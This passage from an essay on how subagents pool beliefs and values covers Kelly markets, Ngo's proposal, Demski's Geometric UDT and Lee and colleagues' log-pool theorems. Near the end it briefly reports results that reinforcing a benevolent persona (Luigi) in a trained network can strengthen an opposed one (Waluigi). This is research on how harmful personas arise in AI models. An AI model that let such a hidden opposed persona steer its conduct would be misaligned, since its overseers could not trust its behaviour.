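Suppose a subagent D wants to go hiking, and the weekend will be free only if the coin lands heads. D thinks the coin is fair, but it has more use for influence after heads, so it counts the logarithm of its wealth double in that case. If D puts a fraction $a$ of its money on heads, it will choose $a$ to maximise

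$$0.5\times 2\ln a+0.5\ln(1-a),$$

which gives $a=2/3$. An ordinary Kelly bettor who thought heads had a two-thirds chance would make the same bet.

D trades with C, who also thinks the coin is fair but values wealth equally either way. Each has 100 dollars. The price of a claim to 1 dollar if the coin lands heads is the average of 2/3 and 1/2, or 58.3 cents. After heads D has 114.29 dollars and C has 85.71, and after tails D has 80 and C has 120. Both are glad to trade, although they agree about the coin, because D gets more money in the case where it values money more.

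If they do this on every flip, D slowly goes broke. One heads and one tails together multiply the ratio of D's wealth to C's by 8/9, so after 20 heads and 20 tails D has less than 9% of the money. D's belief was exactly right, but it lost as much as if it had wrongly forecast a 2/3 chance of heads. If the chance of heads were 2/3, D would end up with nearly all the money, even though its belief would be wrong.

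D has no complaint about any single trade, but an agent that treats wealth as a record of accuracy will trust D and C differently even when they make the same forecast. The price will also mislead it. If, because the market price is higher, it buys for 55 cents a contract that pays a dollar when a fair coin lands heads, it loses five cents on average.

Critch's rule for a coalition avoids part of this problem. It multiplies D's weight by the probability D gave to what happened. How much D values the free weekend stays in D's utility, so it affects only decisions about that weekend. In the market, D's wealth depends on both its probabilities and how much it values the weekend, so D's interest in one weekend changes its influence over everything the agent does later.

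### What betting rates reveal

People who buy insurance are in D's position. Suppose a homeowner has 400,000 dollars, of which 300,000 is in the house. They value money logarithmically and think the house has a 0.2% chance of burning down this year. A dollar after a fire is worth four times as much to them as a dollar without one, so they would pay about 0.8 cents for the first dollar of cover. Someone who took that price as the homeowner's probability of a fire would get about 0.8%, four times the homeowner's actual estimate.

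Nau, in *Research Summary*, gives the general result. The probabilities that people reveal by betting are proportional to their true probabilities multiplied by the value to them of one more dollar in each case:

$$\pi_i(\omega)\propto p_i(\omega)\,u_i'(\omega).$$

Here $p_i(\omega)$ is person $i$'s probability for outcome $\omega$, and $u_i'(\omega)$ is their marginal utility of money if $\omega$ occurs. Economists call $\pi_i$ a risk-neutral probability because someone who believed it and didn't mind risk would accept the same small bets as person $i$.

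Trading makes these betting rates equal even when beliefs differ. *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) shows that in equilibrium every trader's risk-neutral probability equals the market price. Once A and B have traded at 35 cents, each would pay 35 cents for one more heads ticket, although A still believes 60% and B still believes 10%. Someone who asked for their betting rates only after the trading would wrongly conclude that A and B had the same beliefs.

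"Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities", by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler (reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), compares three ways to measure an expert's probability for an event: lotteries, scoring rules that pay for accuracy, and promissory notes. All three recover the true belief if the expert values money in proportion to the amount. Otherwise, lotteries still work if the expert has no other stake in the event, and the other two work if the payments are also very small. When the expert has another stake and does not value money in proportion to the amount, all three can give the wrong answer. Subagents will often have another stake, since what the agent does next usually depends on what happens.

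Looking at more choices does not solve the problem. Multiply someone's probability for each outcome by any positive number, divide their utility in that outcome by the same number, and they will make exactly the same choices. (The new probabilities also need rescaling to sum to one.)

Robert Nau, a decision theorist, thinks this matters less than it seems. *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities* (Nau 1995) shows that small bets only partly separate a person's beliefs from their values, but still contain enough information to find the person's best decision. *De Finetti was Right* (Nau 2001) goes further and argues that there is no numerical measure of pure belief, free of attitudes to money. Betting rates do exist, and Nau considers them good enough for statistics, decision analysis and economics. He also finds that they follow Bayes' rule when the person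 has no intrinsic interest in the experiment.

This is a good defence for one person deciding alone, because the best choice depends only on probability multiplied by value. It helps much less when several subagents have to share influence. To decide how much to trust D's next forecast, the agent needs to know whether D staked two-thirds on heads because it expected heads or because it wanted to go hiking.

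### Markets for beliefs, auctions for actions, votes for values

One way to keep values and beliefs apart is to use bets only for beliefs. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government that does this. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, such as GDP adjusted for leisure, health and the environment. Speculators would bet on how high this measure would be if a policy were adopted and how high it would be if the policy were not. Bets on whichever case didn't happen would be refunded. If market prices clearly implied that the policy would raise welfare, the policy would become law.

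The bets pay out according to the measure of welfare, so voters must first decide questions such as whether leisure should count for more than income. The market can only estimate which policies would score well on the measure they choose.

In March 2025, Richard Ngo sketched a similar division within a single mind, with a third mechanism for choosing actions. He started from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which a goal is a prediction held so firmly that the agent changes the world to fit it. Ngo thought the theory didn't explain how goals within one agent compete, and he looked for procedures that would give subagents little reason to cheat.

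He chose prediction markets for beliefs, because averaging forecasts gives subagents a reason to exaggerate, as A and B did. A market also lets subagents specialise and rewards them for spotting inconsistencies.

He preferred auctions for choosing actions, because wanting a plan to happen is different from expecting it. Someone who expects a holiday in Lisbon can profit by betting on the flight alone, but a person who wants the holiday needs the flight, the hotel and the time off, so one plan has to control several actions at once. Choosing the plan with the highest claimed value would reward exaggeration. In an auction, subagents would bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward it earned, so a subagent that expected a reward of 10 would not bid 12.

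He chose voting to handle values, since no later observation can settle a bet on them. He favoured random ballots, in which each option's chance of being chosen is its share of the votes. This produces a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent can judge a plan by how closely its expected results match that distribution.

If each voter cares only about its favourite, random ballots give the same result as the Nash bargain behind Thompson sampling, with vote shares as the weights. Voters can often do better by agreeing on a compromise. Suppose two voters each have half the votes, and each values its own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.8. Each expects 0.5 if both vote for their favourites, but gets 0.8 if both vote for the compromise.

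But if one voter goes back to its favourite while the other supports the compromise, the first expects 0.9 and the second only 0.4. The compromise therefore needs an agreement that both will keep. Ngo expects voters to form coalitions of this kind, but notes that voters who can bargain also gain by starting from extreme positions.

Of the three mechanisms, the vote is the main one for settling disagreements about values, because the auction also needs a reward that reflects what the agent wants. But the vote has no counterpart to Bayes' rule, so the proposal doesn't explain whether or how vote shares should change over time.

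The mechanisms may also be hard to keep separate, since the same subagents take part in all of them. If D has won the auction for free weekends, it has a stake in heads, and its bets in the prediction market will reflect that stake. Paying D in something it values equally after heads and tails would remove the distortion, but influence is worth more to D when the weekend is free.

Ngo calls the proposal vague and tentative. He conjectures that subagents bargaining over how to make decisions would often end up with something like it, and takes Critch's theorem as evidence that they would agree to a prediction market. The theorem supports giving more influence to subagents that forecast better. But A would have refused to bet its majority on the novel, so a self-interested subagent with enough weight may reject the market.

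### Could values have a market of their own?

A reader of Ngo's proposal suggested running a second market for values, using Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's decision theory. The theory gives each event $E$ two measures, its probability $P(E)$ and its probability multiplied by its expected utility, $Q(E)$, so the expected utility is $Q(E)/P(E)$. If all utilities are positive and average one, $Q$ sums to one just as $P$ does, so tickets could in principle be traded on both.

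Suppose D values a weekend after heads twice as much as one after tails. $P$ gives heads 1/2 and $Q$ gives it 2/3, so the utilities, $Q/P$, are 4/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails. D's bets against C followed $Q$.

D's preferences alone do not determine $P$ and $Q$ uniquely. If we replace $P$ with the average of $P$ and $Q$ and leave $Q$ unchanged, the new $P$ gives heads a probability of 7/12, and the utilities of heads and tails become 8/7 and 4/5. Any event whose utility was $r$ now has utility $2r/(1+r)$, which increases with $r$, so the ranking of events stays the same. D's preferences therefore fit a 50% or a 58.3% belief in heads equally well, and the subagents would have to agree on how to separate $P$ from $Q$ before they could run two markets.

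Settling the bets is a bigger problem, because the outcome would depend on whatever the coalition eventually agreed to value, which the reader accepted was somewhat circular. Garrabrant's work on logical induction, which prices mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, faces a similar difficulty, but a mathematical proof can come from outside the market. The coalition's eventual values depend on which subagents have influence, so a subagent that bets on its own values has a reason to get the coalition to adopt them. It could then win the bet without giving the others any reason to change their minds.

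People's values can change as they learn, even without bets. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extend Jeffrey and Bolker's framework to agents who refine their values. They prove that when both sides of a conflict refine their values, this characteristically turns a zero-sum game into one where both can gain, and leads to a Nash bargain that is better for both.

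For example, suppose two subagents each want all of Saturday, so an equal split gives each half of what it wants. On reflection, one realises that it only wanted a quiet morning, and the other that it only wanted to see friends in the evening. Both can now have everything they want, without either having to lose influence for having wanted the wrong thing.

### When the subagents are guesses about what someone wants

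Sometimes a disagreement about values is a disagreement about a fact. If two hypotheses differ about what a person wants, watching that person can show which is right. In *Geometric UDT* (November 2025), Demski asks how a machine should learn human values in this way if it uses updateless decision theory (UDT). Before seeing any evidence, a UDT agent chooses the complete plan that is best according to its prior, and then keeps to it. The plan can call for different actions depending on the evidence, so the agent can often act as if it had learned, without ever updating.

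In Demski's example, humans value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability. A superintelligent machine can find out which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling a world with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Filling it with the wrong one is worth nothing. The best plan is to find out which one humans value and then make it, which has an expected utility of 95.

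The difficulty comes from what Demski calls nosy neighbours, which are values that also apply to worlds other than one's own. If the puppy hypothesis is true, humans care equally about puppies in their own world and in the world where humans value rainbows instead. Someone might hold such values by caring about events in a detailed simulation of the other world, or about patterns in mathematics. Demski's example is caring, purely in the abstract, about what happens in the Game of Life, a simple system of cells on a grid.

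| Plan | Expected utility if values stop at one's own world | Expected utility if values cover both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans in that world value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the last column the machine always makes rainbows, whatever it learns about humans. The rainbow hypothesis gets 200 and the puppy hypothesis gets 0. The choice also depends on treating the two scales as comparable. If we doubled the numbers for puppies, the machine would always make puppies.

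Demski proposes that the hypotheses should bargain instead. The fallback is the plan that an agent using ordinary updating would follow. Write $U_h(\pi)$ for what hypothesis $h$ expects from plan $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ for the fallback. Among plans that leave no hypothesis worse off than the fallback, the machine chooses the one that maximises

$$\prod_h\bigl(U_h(\pi)-U_h(\pi_0)\bigr)^{P(h)}.$$

Demski also considers leaving out the exponents, but they make the result depend less on how finely one divides the hypotheses.

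Here the fallback is to make whatever humans in that world value, which scores 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis. No plan can score higher under one hypothesis without scoring lower under the other, so the machine keeps the fallback.

Bargaining changes the plan when the worlds differ in what they can produce most of. Suppose each world can produce 50 units of what its own humans value or 90 units of what the others value. The fallback gives each hypothesis 50. If the machine makes puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, each hypothesis gets 90. This plan is the Nash bargain, and it is better than the fallback under both hypotheses. But the humans who switch the machine on will see it fill their world with something they don't value. If they turn out not to care about the other world, they will have gained nothing.

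### Giving up the honest prior

Any plan that can't be improved for one hypothesis without harming another can be interpreted as maximising expected utility under some prior. Demski calls the prior that fits the bargain the fair prior, and the prior that reflects how likely each hypothesis seems the honest prior. In the example with nosy neighbours, the honest prior is 50% each. The fair prior gives puppies 10/19, or about 52.6%, which makes 90 for puppies and 100 for rainbows equal when multiplied by their probabilities. The machine is still indifferent between all ways of dividing the two worlds under the fair prior, so it needs the bargain to choose 90 and 100.

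This scores 95 in expected utility under the honest prior, while always making rainbows would score 100. Demski accepts the lower score because the honest prior can lead the machine to ignore the correct values even after overwhelming evidence for them. The result still satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility, including independence, because the bargain happens once, at the start.

A reader objected that if both hypotheses give equal weight to both worlds, there is no point in finding out which world one is in, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that this would be right if even odds were the best description of what humans want, but that if humans really want one thing and are unsure which, making only rainbows risks an avoidable catastrophe. Demski added that Geometric UDT is better by one's true values, whatever they are.

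If humans value rainbows, the bargain gives them 100, whereas always making rainbows would give them 200. The bargain still guarantees that neither hypothesis does worse than it would under ordinary updating. I think this guarantee is valuable to a cautious agent when a mistake would be permanent, but an agent that trusts its prior and its units could reasonably reject the bargain.

Whether a desire extends to other cases also matters within one person. In Garrabrant's video-game problem, the Nash bargain gave the three best kinds of day for work entirely to work. This assumed that play on one kind of day can make up for play missed on another. If the wish to play on each kind of day instead counts separately, with a fifth of the original weight, every kind of day includes some play. Work gets none of the first kind of day and 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 of the others. Work then gets 67% of its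 possible value instead of 80%, and play gets 46% instead of 40%.

### Hypotheses that want opposite things

Nash bargaining can fail when two hypotheses about what humans want are exact opposites. In the earlier example, swapping puppies and rainbows raises the score under both hypotheses from 50 to 90. If we add one hypothesis that humans want the universe to be as quiet as possible and another that they want it as noisy as possible, a swap that doesn't change the noise leaves both new scores the same. The product of the gains is then 40 × 40 × 0 × 0 = 0. The fallback's product is also zero, so the rule can't choose between the swap and the fallback, although the swap raises two scores and lowers none. A plan that changed the noise would lower the score under one of the new hypotheses.

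One possible fix is to leave out any hypothesis that cannot gain and maximise the product for the rest. But if the machine considers every possible set of values, each has an exact opposite, so no plan can help one without harming another. Demski expects this to happen often with machine learning, where the range of hypotheses is very broad. The essay suggests that the machine might bargain only among a winning coalition of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values. Someone would then have to decide which hypotheses to leave out before knowing which one is right.

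Another reader noticed that the rule also needs its ban on plans that leave a hypothesis worse off. If the machine made nothing, the puppy and rainbow hypotheses would each lose 50. Without exponents, the product of these losses is 2,500, more than the swap's product of 1,600.

### Can a single distribution be both a belief and a goal?

Lee and colleagues do not try to keep beliefs and values apart. In their model, a subagent's distribution $P_i$ over outcomes also gives its values, through the logarithm of each probability. The authors chose the logarithm because language models and many other neural networks learn by maximising the log-probability of their training data. When the subagents combine into a distribution $P$, the change in subagent $i$'s welfare is

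$$\Delta_i=\sum_o P(o)\ln P_i(o)-\sum_o P_i(o)\ln P_i(o).$$

This compares how much the subagent would like the results if events followed $P$ with how much it would like them if events followed its own distribution.

With two outcomes, let $x_i$ be the subagent's probability of heads and $x$ the group's. The formula becomes

$$\Delta_i=(x-x_i)\ln\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}.$$

A subagent that gives heads more than 50% gains whenever the group gives heads an even higher probability. A would therefore gain the most if the group gave heads 100%, although A gives heads only 60%. The log pool of A and B gives heads about 29%, so A loses 0.13 and B loses 0.42.

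Whatever the weights, at least one subagent loses, because the pooled probability always lies between their two beliefs. If both beliefs are on the same side of 50%, the subagent whose belief is further from 50% loses. If they are on opposite sides, as A's and B's are, both subagents lose.

With three outcomes, everyone can gain if they share a favourite. Suppose two subagents must choose between staying at home, going to the cinema and going to the pub:

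| | Home | Cinema | Pub |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Second subagent | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Log pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% |

Under the log pool, each subagent gains about 0.04. Each gets its second choice less often but stays at home more often, which matters more. Lee and colleagues prove that such groups exist for any number of subagents, using a similar construction in which all the subagents share a favourite and each has its own second choice.

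Under the linear pool, both subagents lose about 0.09. The proof that somebody must lose rewrites the change in welfare as

$$\Delta_i=H(P_i)-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_i).$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is never negative. The average of different distributions has more entropy than the members' distributions have on average. The weighted average of the changes in welfare is therefore negative, so at least one member loses.

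### What the theorems mean for markets

The price in a Kelly market is a linear pool, so unless all the members agree, at least one of them does worse by this measure with the pool than with its own distribution. At the Kelly price of 35 cents, A loses about 0.10 and B about 0.55.

Yet both gained from trading in that market, because each subagent holds its own tickets and disagreement therefore creates gains from trade. The theorem of Lee and colleagues doesn't show that trade harms anyone, since in their model everyone has to accept one shared distribution. It would apply to an agent that used market prices as its probabilities of taking each action, because some subagent would then prefer to act alone.

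A log pool can avoid that loss for some groups, but Lee and colleagues prove that for others, no choice of weights lets every subagent gain. They also show that a subagent can gain from joining a group while one of its parts loses. The market that produces a log pool, in which traders have exponential utility, never shifts influence towards better forecasters.

We also can't work out from the pooled distribution which subagents produced it. With equal weights, A's 60% is the log pool of 90% and 20%, but also of 75% and about 43%. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some chance can be split into any number of different subagents. They say that these subagents need not match anything a researcher could find inside a real network.

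Lee and colleagues' results about training need the same caution. Suppose trainers give more weight to a benevolent persona, Luigi, while keeping the network's overall behaviour almost the same. If no persona on Luigi's side loses weight, an opposed persona, Waluigi, must gain some to cancel the change. Lee and colleagues also prove that, for a small fixed amount of change, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. Both results use approximations for small changes, and they describe components of a log pool, which may not behave like personas in a trained model.

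The model's central assumption is that a subagent favours what it predicts. This is reasonable for a language model, whose distribution over next words determines what it writes. The assumption fits a coin toss less well, because B can expect tails without wanting tails, and pooling B's belief with A's doesn't change how the coin lands.

Lee and colleagues also consider subagents whose values are separate from their beliefs, in which case the impossibility with two outcomes no longer holds. Suppose A expects heads but wants tails, while B expects tails but wants heads. The log pool raises the chance of tails from A's 40% to 71% and the chance of heads from B's 10% to 29%, so both count as better off. They really have gained if the pool decides what the agent does, but if it only forecasts the coin, they have only become more hopeful.
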